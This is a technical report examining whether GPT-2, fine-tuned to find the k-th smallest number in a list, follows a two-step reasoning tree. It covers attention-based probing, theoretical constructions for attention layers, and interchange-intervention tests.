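# Whether language models find the k-th smallest number by a stepwise algorithm

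## The selection task and what would count as stepwise reasoning

The k-th smallest task, a standard exercise in computer science, is to find the number that would be k-th in a list of m distinct numbers sorted in ascending order. For the list 42, 7, 95, 18, 63 and k = 3, the answer is 42, since only 7 and 18 are smaller. Ordinary programs solve the task easily. It is used to study neural networks because researchers can write out every step a solver might take and then look for those steps inside a trained network.

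Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained it further on lists of 16 numbers and concluded from its attention weights that it first picks out the k smallest numbers and then chooses the right one among them. The question is whether that conclusion holds. GPT-2 gives its answer at once, with no written working, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it took any intermediate steps.

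Hou and colleagues draw the two steps as a reasoning tree, a diagram of the steps that lead to an answer. For the list above, the tree has three leaves, 7, 18 and 42, each connected to a single root, 42. The tree omits 63 and 95. Because 42 is both a leaf and the root, evidence that the network has singled it out as one of the three smallest numbers is hard to distinguish from evidence that the network has already found the answer.

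### From list to answer in one pass

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Hou and colleagues used only numbers that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) reports that every integer up to 521 has its own token, as do 916 of the first 10,000. So 42 enters the network as one symbol rather than a 4 followed by a 2. Nothing in that symbol marks it as smaller than 63, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers from data.

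Each token becomes a vector (a row of numbers) at its own position in the text. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the GPT-2 that Hou and colleagues studied. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads let one position collect information from others, and its MLP then transforms each position's vector separately, without looking at any other position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a head at position i in essentially this form:

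$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

The vector at position j is x_j, and the learned matrix W determines what the head copies from it. The weight a_ij is how much position i draws on position j. For each i, the weights sum to one, and together the weights for all positions form the head's attention pattern. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that where a head copies from and what it copies are separate matters. An attention pattern therefore shows where information came from but not what the information was. If a head puts a third of its weight on each of 7, 18 and 42, it might be copying their values, the fact that they occur, or something the rest of the network doesn't use.

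The condition j ≤ i in the formula is the causal mask, which limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. In the example list, the position of 42 comes first, so it has access only to 42. The position of 18 has access to 42, 7, 95 and 18. Only the last position, which holds 63, has access to the whole list, and the network's answer comes from that position's vector after the final layer. Computation at the position of 42 cannot establish that 42 is third smallest, because the two smaller numbers come later.

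Each layer adds to a position's vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe this stream as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it. If an early layer produces an intermediate result for a later layer to use, the result must be in the residual stream between them, where researchers can look for it.

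A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it yields one output token. Transformers process all positions in parallel, so the iterative process runs along the depth of the network and not along the length of the input, as *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) puts it. A 12-layer network therefore has at most 12 sequential rounds of attention. Hou and colleagues trained a separate GPT-2 for each k and did not include k in the input, so each network has to encode its k in its weights.

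### Procedures that give the same answer

Many procedures find the k-th smallest number. Four are enough to show the problem.

| Procedure | What it produces on the way (42, 7, 95, 18, 63; k = 3) | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and index | The sorted list 7, 18, 42, 63, 95 | Take the third entry |
| Remove the minimum k − 1 times | The list without 7, then the list without 7 and 18 | Take the minimum of what remains |
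| Narrow to the k smallest | The set of 7, 18 and 42 | Take its largest member |
| Count the numbers at or below each value | 3 for 42, 1 for 7, 5 for 95, 2 for 18, 4 for 63 | Take the number whose count is 3 |

All four return the correct number on every list, so checking answers cannot tell them apart. They differ in their intermediate results. Sorting, repeated removal and narrowing each produce one that the last step needs before it can begin. Repeated removal is the most sequential. For k = 8, it takes seven removals and then a final search for the minimum, which would use most of the layers in a 12-layer network.

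Counting is the awkward case. The five counts do not depend on one another, so a network can work them all out side by side. Weiss and colleagues use counting to sort in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each position counts how many numbers are smaller than its own, and a further attention step then moves every number to its place. In that form counting is itself a stepwise solution, because an earlier layer produces ranks and a later layer uses them. But it need not take that form. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks with a single layer that sort well, apparently from a tally of which symbols occur, and in a one-layer network there is no later layer to read anything. (RASP describes transformers without a causal mask. GPT-2 would have to bring the comparisons together at the last position.)

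So a network could work in steps without following the reasoning tree. It could compute ranks in one layer and use them in the next without ever forming the set of the k smallest numbers. A researcher who searched that network for the set would still find it, because the ranks determine it. The numbers with a count of 3 or less are the leaves of the tree, and the number with a count of exactly 3 is the root. A number belongs to the k smallest exactly when it is no larger than the answer, so only a small step remains in the tree once the set has been picked out.

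### What "shortcut" means

The usual rival to a stepwise solution is a shortcut, and researchers use that word for quite different things.

Hou and colleagues treat a shortcut as a memorised answer. They begin by asking whether language models reason through a problem or recall something from their training text.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on familiar data but fails on data of a different kind. In its toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same placement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. The paper distinguishes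 shortcuts from overfitting, where a network fails even on new examples of the familiar kind. A network that had only memorised its training lists would therefore be overfitting rather than using a shortcut.

A rule like that for selection would be to output the number on the list closest to 92, which is about the average third smallest number in a list of 16 drawn at random from 1 to 521. This rule would be right on roughly a quarter of such lists, but on a list of numbers between 300 and 521 it would always return the smallest. Its accuracy is far too low to explain GPT-2's results, since Hou and colleagues required a test accuracy above 90 per cent. Any pattern of this kind that GPT-2 did learn must be much more precise. For example, it could be a comparison that is reliable for numbers far apart but unreliable for close ones, since random lists seldom contain close numbers where confusing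 them would change the answer.

In the third usage, a shortcut need not be wrong. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study automata, simple machines that read an input one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each. A network that imitates the machine one update per layer needs T layers for an input of T symbols. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it computes the same states with a depth that grows more slowly than T. For example, an automaton can check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by switching between two states at each 1. A transformer can get the same correct answer by adding up all the 1s in a single attention layer and using the MLP to check whether the total is odd.

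The selection task can also be solved one number at a time, with a method that reads the list from left to right and keeps the three smallest numbers so far. On the example list, it would hold 42, then 7 and 42, then 7, 42 and 95, and then 7, 18 and 42 from the point where it reads 18. A list of 16 numbers takes 16 updates, which is more than the number of layers in GPT-2. Even a network that narrows the list and then takes the largest remaining number would therefore have to do most of the narrowing in parallel. This makes the two-step solution that Hou and colleagues describe a shortcut in the sense of Liu and colleagues, so saying that a network "takes a shortcut" does not by itself contradict the claim that it works in steps.

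The usages can also apply to the same network. Liu and colleagues found that the parallel solutions their transformers learned were often brittle, performing poorly on sequence lengths absent from training. Even when a parallel method is correct in theory, the version a network learns may be a pattern that fails on new data.

### Why memorised lists are not the explanation

A short calculation rules out memorised answers, at least for whole lists. Hou and colleagues trained each GPT-2 on 0.98 million random lists, with 10,000 more for validation and testing. The calculation assumes that the lists draw on 256 different numbers, the smallest pool in the harder versions of their experiment and therefore the one that makes memorisation easiest.

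The answer does not depend on the order of the list, so it is enough to count sets of 16 numbers:

$$\binom{256}{16} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}$$

The training data cover about one in 10^19 of these sets. The chance that any of the 10,000 held-out lists repeats a training set, in any order, is about 10^4 × 10^6 / 10^25, or one in 10^15. With all the integers from 1 to 521 in the pool, the number of sets rises to about 10^30. A million lists could plausibly cover the possible sets only if the pool shrank to about 24 numbers, which allow 735,471 sets. The answers also can't come from GPT-2's original training text, because the network got none of the lists right before Hou and colleagues trained it on the task.

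A network could, however, easily store which of two numbers is smaller. A pool of 256 numbers contains only 32,640 pairs, and each list of 16 contains 120 of them, so every pair appears about 3,600 times in training. *Integer tokenization is insane* argues that GPT-2 must do most small additions from memory because it receives each number as a separate symbol, and the same may well be true of the order of the numbers. All four procedures need that order, and storing it is not the same as memorising answers to the task.

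That leaves patterns that fail on new data and correct parallel computations, and both are practical concerns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, where a repeated input is likewise very unlikely. They found networks that were equally accurate but used different algorithms.

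### Four tests of a stepwise solution

A claim that GPT-2 narrows the list to the k smallest numbers and then takes the largest of them is true only if the network passes four tests.

1. The presence test: the network's internal values contain the intermediate result. A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on those values, can tell which numbers are the k smallest.
2. The order test: the set of the k smallest becomes readable at an earlier layer than the answer does.
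3. The use test: later layers read the set and depend on it.
4. The swap test: if a researcher changes the set inside the network, the answer changes in the way the algorithm predicts.

The presence test is easy to pass. The list itself determines the k smallest numbers, so a powerful enough probe could compute them even if the network had not, and a network that counts ranks would also pass. The order test adds only limited evidence, because a network could form the set early and still reach its answer by another route. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the information may be "accidentally encoded but not actually used". Ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see whether its performance falls, bears on the use test. It can show that a part matters, but not what information the part carried.

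The swap test is more demanding, but replacing the whole set of three smallest numbers would be weak evidence. If 11, 24 and 30 from another list replaced 7, 18 and 42, the output should change to 30, but it would also change to 30 if the copied activations already contained the finished answer. Changing one member is a better test. Researchers could run the network on a second list, 42, 7, 9, 18, 63, in which 42 is only fourth smallest. They would then copy the part of the residual stream that records whether 42 belongs to the three smallest, and insert it into the run on the original list. A network that takes the largest member of the set should now output 18, because only 7 and 18 remain. In a network that works by counting, the copied part would be the rank of 42, which would become 4. No number would then have rank 3, so the procedure would give no answer. If the network had already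 computed its answer elsewhere, it would still output 42.

This operation is an interchange intervention. A researcher first needs an alignment, which specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. Under the strict definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a single swap on which the network and algorithm disagree refutes the match under that alignment. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the two agree. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), researchers are "licensed to claim" that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network because of this kind of causal match.

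Passing the test still does not identify a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network. A swap can distinguish between algorithms only when they predict different outputs, as they do when only 42 is removed from the set.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a true claim about which algorithm a network implements may still explain little. It ties good explanation to generalisation, so someone who attributes a general algorithm to a system should expect it to behave correctly on new versions of the task. Narrowing to the three smallest numbers works as well on 17 numbers as on 16, and it works equally well when 41, 42 and 43 are next to each other on the list. If a network passes every swap on random lists of 16 but fails on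 these variations, it narrows only under the conditions of its training, and the procedure in the table is too general a description of what it learned.

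## What attention layers can compute in theory

A transformer with a single attention layer can find the k-th smallest number exactly, with attention that treats every number on the list alike. An accurate network therefore need not narrow the list to its k smallest numbers, and finding out whether it does requires looking inside it.

### A solution with one attention layer

This construction is the report's own, but its first step has a published precedent. Suppose the possible numbers run from 1 to V and the list holds m distinct ones. Each number has its own coordinate, so the vector for 5 has a 1 in the fifth place and 0 everywhere else. An attention head at the last position gives every position in the list the same weight, 1/m, and so outputs the average of the m vectors. Multiplying by m, which is always 16 in the experiments of Hou and colleagues, gives a vector with a 1 for each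 number in the list and a 0 for each number absent from it. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) uses the same kind of head to count how often each token occurs in a sequence.

The MLP does the rest. Let c(v) be the count of listed numbers at or below v. This is the sum of the first v entries of the tally, so it is linear in the tally, and the first matrix of the MLP can compute it for every v at once. The MLP then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

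$$s(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(c(v)-k+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c(v)-k)$$

If c(v) is k − 1 or less, both terms are 0. If c(v) is k or more, the first term exceeds the second by exactly 1. So s(v) is 0 below the k-th smallest number and 1 from that number on. The difference s(v) − s(v−1), with s(0) set to 0, is therefore 1 at the k-th smallest number and 0 everywhere else. Taking differences is also linear, so the second matrix of the MLP can do it.

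Here is the calculation for the list 5, 2, 6, 3 with k = 3 and possible values from 1 to 6.

| v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c(v) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ReLU(c(v) − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(c(v) − 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s(v) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s(v) − s(v−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only 1 in the bottom row is at 5, the third smallest number.

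To produce this answer, the model gives 5, 2, 6 and 3 an attention weight of 1/4 each. The reasoning tree for the list has the leaves 2, 3 and 5 and omits 6, but 6 gets the same weight as the other numbers. A different k changes two constants in the MLP, but the attention weights stay equal. There is also no later layer that could use an intermediate result. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, this is a harmless shortcut, meaning a correct parallel computation.

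GPT-2 has enough room for this construction. With numbers up to 521, the tally takes 521 of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's vectors, and the MLP needs two hidden units per value, or 1,042 of the 3,072 available in each layer. Each head carries only 64 coordinates, so nine of the twelve heads in a layer would have to share the tally, all with flat attention. This only counts the available space and ignores complications such as GPT-2's smoothed version of ReLU and the fact that the vector at the last position also contains that position's own number. Still, GPT-2's size doesn't show that it must have followed the tree.

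Because the method multiplies by a fixed m, it is correct for one list length and wrong for others unless the network also corrects for length. If a network built for lists of 16 with k = 3 receives 24 numbers, each entry of its tally is 2/3 instead of 1, and the largest difference falls on the fourth smallest number instead of the third. On a list of 32, the fifth and sixth smallest tie for the largest difference. Liu and colleagues saw a related failure in networks trained to check whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Accuracy dropped on strings whose number of 1s was rare in training, which is consistent with the MLP having learned the right response only to familiar totals.

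### When one layer is not enough

The tally is cheap in depth and expensive in width. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, prove that a narrow network cannot get the same result cheaply. In their setting the inputs vary continuously, and a head must retrieve the item with the k-th largest attention score to within a precision ε. For k of 2 or more, the MLPs then need a number of parameters of at least the order of

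$$\varepsilon^{\,1-\frac{T-k-1}{n+1}}$$

where T is the length of the list and n the width of the vectors. With T = 16, k = 3 and n = 2, the exponent is −3, so a tenfold gain in precision costs a thousandfold more parameters. With n = 64, the exponent is positive and the bound excludes nothing. The trouble starts when lists are much longer than vectors are wide, and 16 numbers in GPT-2 are nowhere near that.

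Some tasks call for a second layer. Yu and colleagues' example is finding the smallest value of 2(1 + x·y) over all pairs of vectors x and y in a list. Two layers with one head each can do this with a number of parameters that grows in proportion to 1/ε. The first layer finds the best partner for each vector, and the second takes the minimum over those results. A single layer needs a number of parameters that grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent that rises with the length of the list. Selection avoids this problem because each listed number adds 1 to c(v) for every v at or above it, and a single attention layer computes a sum of separate contributions.

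A task with two parts may also need a second head rather than a second layer. In *Transformer Heads Looking for Order*, van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer with two heads can check whether every 0 in a bit string comes before every 1, for strings of any length, but that no one-layer transformer with a single head can. The first head supplies the position of the last 0, the second supplies the position of the first 1, and the MLP checks that the two are next to each other.

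### Why the first layer cannot pick out the k smallest

A head computes its weights with softmax, which raises e to the power of each position's score and divides by the total:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The ratio between two attention weights depends only on their scores. In the first layer, a number's score depends on the number itself, its position and the token at the last position, but not on the rest of the list.

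A first-layer attention head cannot select the three smallest numbers in a list. In the list 42, 7, 95, 18, 63, a head that did so would give 42 and 7 equal weight. Replacing 95 with 9 means 42 is no longer among the three smallest, so the head would have to give it no weight. But 42, 7 and the final 63 are in the same places in both lists, so the ratio between the first-layer weights on 42 and 7 has to be the same.

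A later head can attend to exactly the k smallest numbers if the vector at the last position already contains a cut-off between the k-th smallest number and the next one up. Such a cut-off is almost the answer, so this attention pattern could be a by-product of an answer that an earlier layer has more or less reached. Alternatively, each position could compute whether its own number is among the k smallest, but the causal mask limits most positions to part of the list.

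### Finding the minimum, and the price of a long list

The smallest number is easier. A head can find it in the first layer if smaller numbers get higher scores. Suppose that the minimum scores g more than each of n competitors, all of which have equal scores. Its weight is then

$$\frac{1}{1+n e^{-g}}$$

The weight exceeds one half only if g is greater than log n (the natural logarithm), which is 2.8 for n = 16 and 6.9 for n = 1,000. For a weight of 99 per cent, g has to be 7.4 for n = 16 and 11.5 for n = 1,000. Repeated removal could use one such head per layer, with each head finding the smallest number greater than the one found in the previous layer.

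The log n rule holds in the special case where all the competitors trail the top score by the same fixed gap. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score and show that this count determines how sharp the scores have to be. Distinct whole numbers can require less sharpness. If the score drops by β for each unit increase in a number, the competitors' contributions form a geometric series, and the minimum keeps an attention weight of at least 1 − e^(−β) however long the list is. A β of 0.7 is therefore enough to give the minimum half the attention weight.

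This requires a wide range of scores. With a β of 0.7, the highest and lowest scores for the numbers from 1 to 521 are 364 apart. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured this spread in two of Google's Gemma language models as they processed a file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 across the heads of the smaller model and 5.8 across those of the larger one, and the highest value for any head was 33.

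If a head scores numbers by size alone, with a spread of 5.7 between its highest and lowest scores, it divides its attention among several numbers. On a list of 16 evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 521, the three smallest would receive about 32, 22 and 15 per cent of the weight. These three are the leaves of the tree for k = 3, so the leaves would receive over two thirds of the attention, even though the head has not selected a set and would produce the same pattern for any other k. Anyone who infers a reasoning tree from attention weights has to rule out that the weights come from such a head.

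Veličković and colleagues also prove that if the scores in an attention head never differ by more than δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n on a list of n items. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary has bounded scores, so its attention must spread out as the list grows, with every weight falling towards zero. To see how this affects accuracy, they trained a network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set of at most 16, then tested it on larger sets.

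| Items in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Sharpening softmax at test time whenever the weights were too spread out helped only a little, raising accuracy to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items and 14.0 per cent at 16,384. One reason is that on big sets the largest item no longer always received the highest score, so extra sharpness can favour the wrong item.

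One remedy is to let the scores grow with the length of the input. The two heads in the bit-string construction do this, since their scores include the position number and the winner leads by at least n. Developers of long-context models use milder versions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyse a simplified model in which the right factor is log n. A much smaller factor makes attention uniform, and a much larger one makes each token attend only to itself. But Hayase and Karakida found that the language model Qwen-7B-Chat did best with log n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5 when they ran it on texts longer than those in its training.

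None of this is an obstacle for lists of 16 numbers. A spread of 5.7 lets the top item take 95 per cent of the weight among 16 items, but only 23 per cent among 1,000. In theory, then, a network trained on short lists can have a sharp minimum-finding head, but there is reason to expect trouble on long lists. The tally has a different problem with long lists. Its attention is flat, so each of the m numbers contributes only 1/m to the average, and neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as m grows.

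### Many steps in few layers

A left-to-right scan that keeps the three smallest numbers so far needs more updates than GPT-2 has layers, but Liu and colleagues show how a transformer can carry out such a process in fewer sequential steps. They treat each input symbol as a rule that maps every state of an automaton to a next state. Two neighbouring rules can be combined into one, and a layer can do this for many pairs at once. Sixteen rules become eight, then four, two and one, which takes four rounds instead of 16. They prove that every automaton can be simulated this way with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that a large class of automata needs only a fixed depth at any length.

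The general theorem doesn't help with selection directly, because the required width grows with the number of states. The states of the scan are the sets of up to three numbers, and there are about 23.6 million of these for numbers up to 521. Combining neighbours still works, though. Each position can hold the three smallest numbers of a block of the list, and two blocks can be merged by keeping the three smallest of their six numbers. Four rounds of merging cover 16 numbers, and a fifth layer takes the largest of the three that remain. This network would be fully stepwise, with the leaves of the tree in place before the root. The two steps that Hou and colleagues describe are therefore also possible in GPT-2, but not necessary.

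Networks can learn compressed solutions through training. Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata with inputs of length 100, and the best of 20 runs reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on every automaton. It was harder to identify which compressed solution a network had learned. Some attention patterns matched a construction from the proofs, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks as a whole matched it.

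How far can this compression go when each step depends on the one before? Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, study chains of facts such as "a leads to b" and "b leads to c", in scrambled order. Given a starting item, the network has to output the item a fixed number of steps along. They assume very wide vectors and simple rules for how information moves. The first layer joins the two halves of each fact. In every later layer, a position takes in everything held by any earlier position with which it shares an item. Stretches of the chain thus grow by joining other stretches, at one end or at both, and the number of steps that L attention layers can manage lies between

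$$2^{L-1}-1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

The number of steps that a transformer with a given number of layers can manage depends on the order of the facts. Three layers should manage three steps in any order and four steps in some orders. In a test on facts absent from training, a three-layer transformer scored 100 per cent at three steps, 46.1 per cent at four and 25.1 per cent at five.

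Accuracy at four steps depended heavily on the order of the facts. It was about 90 per cent when the third fact came after both the second and the fourth, as the theory requires, and about 20 per cent otherwise. A third of random orders meet this condition, so the two rates average to about 43 per cent, close to the overall score. This agreement is better evidence for the theory than the drop in accuracy alone, since longer chains would probably be harder for any network.

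For GPT-2's 12 layers, the two formulas give 2,047 and 88,573 steps. Real networks have vectors of limited width and will fall far short of that, but depth clearly doesn't rule out GPT-2 chaining a handful of steps. Facts in the middle of the chain are also joined to each other before they are connected to the starting item. A network can therefore depend on every step without taking the steps in the order a person would, and a researcher who expects one step per layer would look for the intermediate results in the wrong places.

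### Training a tree into the layers

Researchers can also make a network follow a tree. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a parity task. The input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits at a secret set of positions. The experiment used 30 bits and 16 secret positions. A tree for this task multiplies the 16 bits in pairs, then multiplies the eight results in pairs, and so on through four levels.

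At first the network received the correct values for all the intermediate products. Each later stage of training blanked out one more level, until only the input bits remained. The four-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy, and its attention clearly matched the tree, since in each layer the position responsible for a product attended to the two values that go into it. Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of training works in general, with one layer per level of the tree and a number of examples that grows only polynomially with input length.

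The task does not require the tree, because a single layer can check parity by counting, as Liu and colleagues showed. The hard part is learning which positions matter. Huang and colleagues start from an earlier theorem, which implies that gradient-based training with limited precision and a polynomial number of examples stays close to chance unless it receives intermediate values. The training supplied those values, and the network's design also followed the tree. Fixed gates assigned each layer to one level, and a special mask limited each position to lower levels. The proof also relies on rounding the attention parameters to whole numbers after every update.

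Hou and colleagues gave GPT-2 lists and answers, without intermediate sets or gates. The parity result therefore proves that a tree can form across successive layers, but it gives no reason to expect one in their network. Selection is also easier to learn than parity, because knowing only the smallest number on a list improves a guess at the third smallest, whereas knowing 15 of the 16 secret bits does not improve a guess at their product.

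A transformer can need fewer layers if it writes out its steps, because each output token brings another forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to trace a path from a goal up to the root of a tree and then reverse it, if it outputs every node on the way. One head finds the next node while the other keeps track of which half of the task is under way. GPT-2 had only a single forward pass, so it could not use written steps in this way.

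In theory, attention layers can find the k-th smallest number by a flat tally in one layer, by block-by-block merging in five, or by repeated removal for any k up to 12. The theory does not determine which method a network learns, and networks with equal accuracy can work differently, as the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues did. The methods leave different traces. With a tally, attention is even at the last position, and no other position holds a set of small numbers. With merging, earlier positions hold the smallest numbers from part of the list. With repeated removal, the smallest number appears first, then the second smallest, and so on, one per layer.

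## Reading a reasoning tree from attention patterns

Theory doesn't establish which method GPT-2 learned. To find out, Hou and colleagues measured how the last position in the list divides its attention. Most of it goes to the k smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the k-th smallest in the upper layers. They interpret this pattern as the two steps of the reasoning tree. The upper-layer finding is solid, but it concerns the final answer. The evidence for the intermediate step, selecting the k smallest numbers, is much weaker because a network that simply attends to low numbers would get similar scores.

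### The eight networks

Hou and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-2, one for each k from 1 to 8. On a list of 16 numbers, higher values of k repeat the same problems from the other end, since the tenth smallest number, for example, is the seventh largest. Each copy went through its 0.98 million training lists twice. Accuracy on new lists fell steadily from 99.63 per cent for k = 1 to 91.29 per cent for k = 8.

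The released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), draws the numbers in each list from a pool of 512. About a fifth of the lists contain a repeated number, which should make little difference to the results.

### From attention weights to two scores

For each list, GPT-2's 12 layers of 12 heads produce 36,864 attention weights, nearly half of which are zero because of the causal mask. Hou and colleagues kept only the weights of the last position, where the model produces its answer, and averaged them across the 12 heads in each layer. This leaves 12 weights for each number on the list, one per layer.

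Their probe, also called MechanisticProbe, receives these 12 weights for one number at a time. It does not receive the number itself or the weights on the other numbers, although the code first divides all the weights by the largest one for that list. The probe classifies a number by finding the eight most similar sets of weights in a collection of labelled examples and taking a vote in which closer examples count for more. One such nearest-neighbour classifier predicts whether the number is among the k smallest. Another is used only on the k smallest and predicts which of them is the k-th, the root of the tree.

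Hou and colleagues chose this simple method to limit how much the probe could learn about the task itself, and it probably worked. The code averages two rounds of testing. In one of them, the membership classifier uses labelled examples from only 32 lists to classify the numbers in 992 others. It could hardly learn a complicated rule from so few examples.

Averaging over heads loses information, as the paper acknowledges. If one head divides its attention equally among 7, 18 and 42, the layer's average can be the same as if three heads each attended to one of them. The averaged weights therefore can't show whether any single part of the network has selected the whole set.

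Hou and colleagues measured each classifier by its macro F1. For a single class, such as "among the k smallest", F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is how many numbers the classifier correctly puts in the class, FP how many it wrongly puts there, and FN how many it wrongly leaves out. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". It is stricter than accuracy when one class is rare. For k = 1, a classifier that always answers "no" is right about 15 of every 16 numbers, but its macro F1 is only 48.4 per cent.

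A GPT-2 with random weights scored 48.38 per cent for k = 1, so its attention carries practically no information about which number is smallest. Hou and colleagues used this random network as their zero point and rescaled every result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{random}}}{100 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

For k = 4, the classifier for the four smallest numbers had a macro F1 of 93.87 per cent on the trained network and 47.42 per cent on the random one. Its score is (93.87 − 47.42) / (100 − 47.42), or 88.34 per cent. Below, the membership score is the score for picking out the k smallest numbers, and the root score is the score for picking out the k-th smallest among them.

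The raw figures behind the root score are inflated because the code averages the F1 for spotting the root with the F1 for a label that is "yes" for every number. At k = 4, the published 96.69 per cent corresponds to an F1 of 93.4 per cent for spotting the root. The second F1 is constant, so it cancels out when the score is rescaled.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives both scores, rounded to the nearest per cent, before and after Hou and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the task.

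| k | Accuracy after training | Membership score before | Membership score after | Root score before | Root score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 7 | 93 | – | – |
| 2 | 99.4 | 6 | 94 | 21 | 98 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 13 | 92 | 14 | 96 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 21 | 88 | 8 | 93 |
| 5 | 93.4 | 24 | 88 | 14 | 88 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 25 | 87 | 11 | 95 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 26 | 77 | below 1 | 92 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22 | 79 | 1 | 94 |

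There is no root score for k = 1, because the only leaf is also the root. GPT-2 got every list wrong before training, yet its membership score was as high as 26 per cent, so its attention must have depended to some extent on the size of the numbers.

Hou and colleagues repeated the measurement with the weights from the first layer only, then the first two, and so on. The membership score was high after the first few layers and rose gradually from there, but the root score did not become high until layer 10. They took this order as support for the two steps.

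They backed this up with several checks. Other random seeds gave roughly the same results. For k = 2, they trained only GPT-2's attention parameters or only its MLPs. Accuracy was 99.31 and 94.11 per cent respectively, against 99.42 per cent for full training, and the attention patterns were much the same in all three cases. They also plotted the attention of every position, using lists rearranged so that the two numbers in the tree were always in the same two places. Most positions showed the same shift from both numbers to the root. They also removed attention heads and found that accuracy depended on the heads sensitive to the size of numbers.

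These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one training run or of keeping only the last position, but they don't show what the pattern means.

### What a random network controls for

In a newly initialised GPT-2, the attention scores are all close to zero, so every position gets nearly the same weight. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore roughly compares it with uniform attention. High probe scores are evidence against the last position attending evenly to the list in every layer, and the tally construction requires only such even attention. They don't rule out a tally in a few heads while other heads attend unevenly, because the probe receives only the average over heads.

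Hou and colleagues call the random network a control task, a term from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). But Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the trained network and randomises the labels, and they proposed it as a complement to random baselines. In their main example, a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the internal values of ELMo, a language model of the time. The control task replaces the parts of speech with 45 tags, assigned at random to the words in the vocabulary. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word, so a high score on the control task shows that much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn.

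The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on real parts of speech, at 97.2 per cent, but reached 71.2 per cent on random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. Hewitt and Liang also found that the same kind of linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Layer-by-layer scores like those for GPT-2 can therefore reflect how easily a probe recognises individual words or numbers in each layer.

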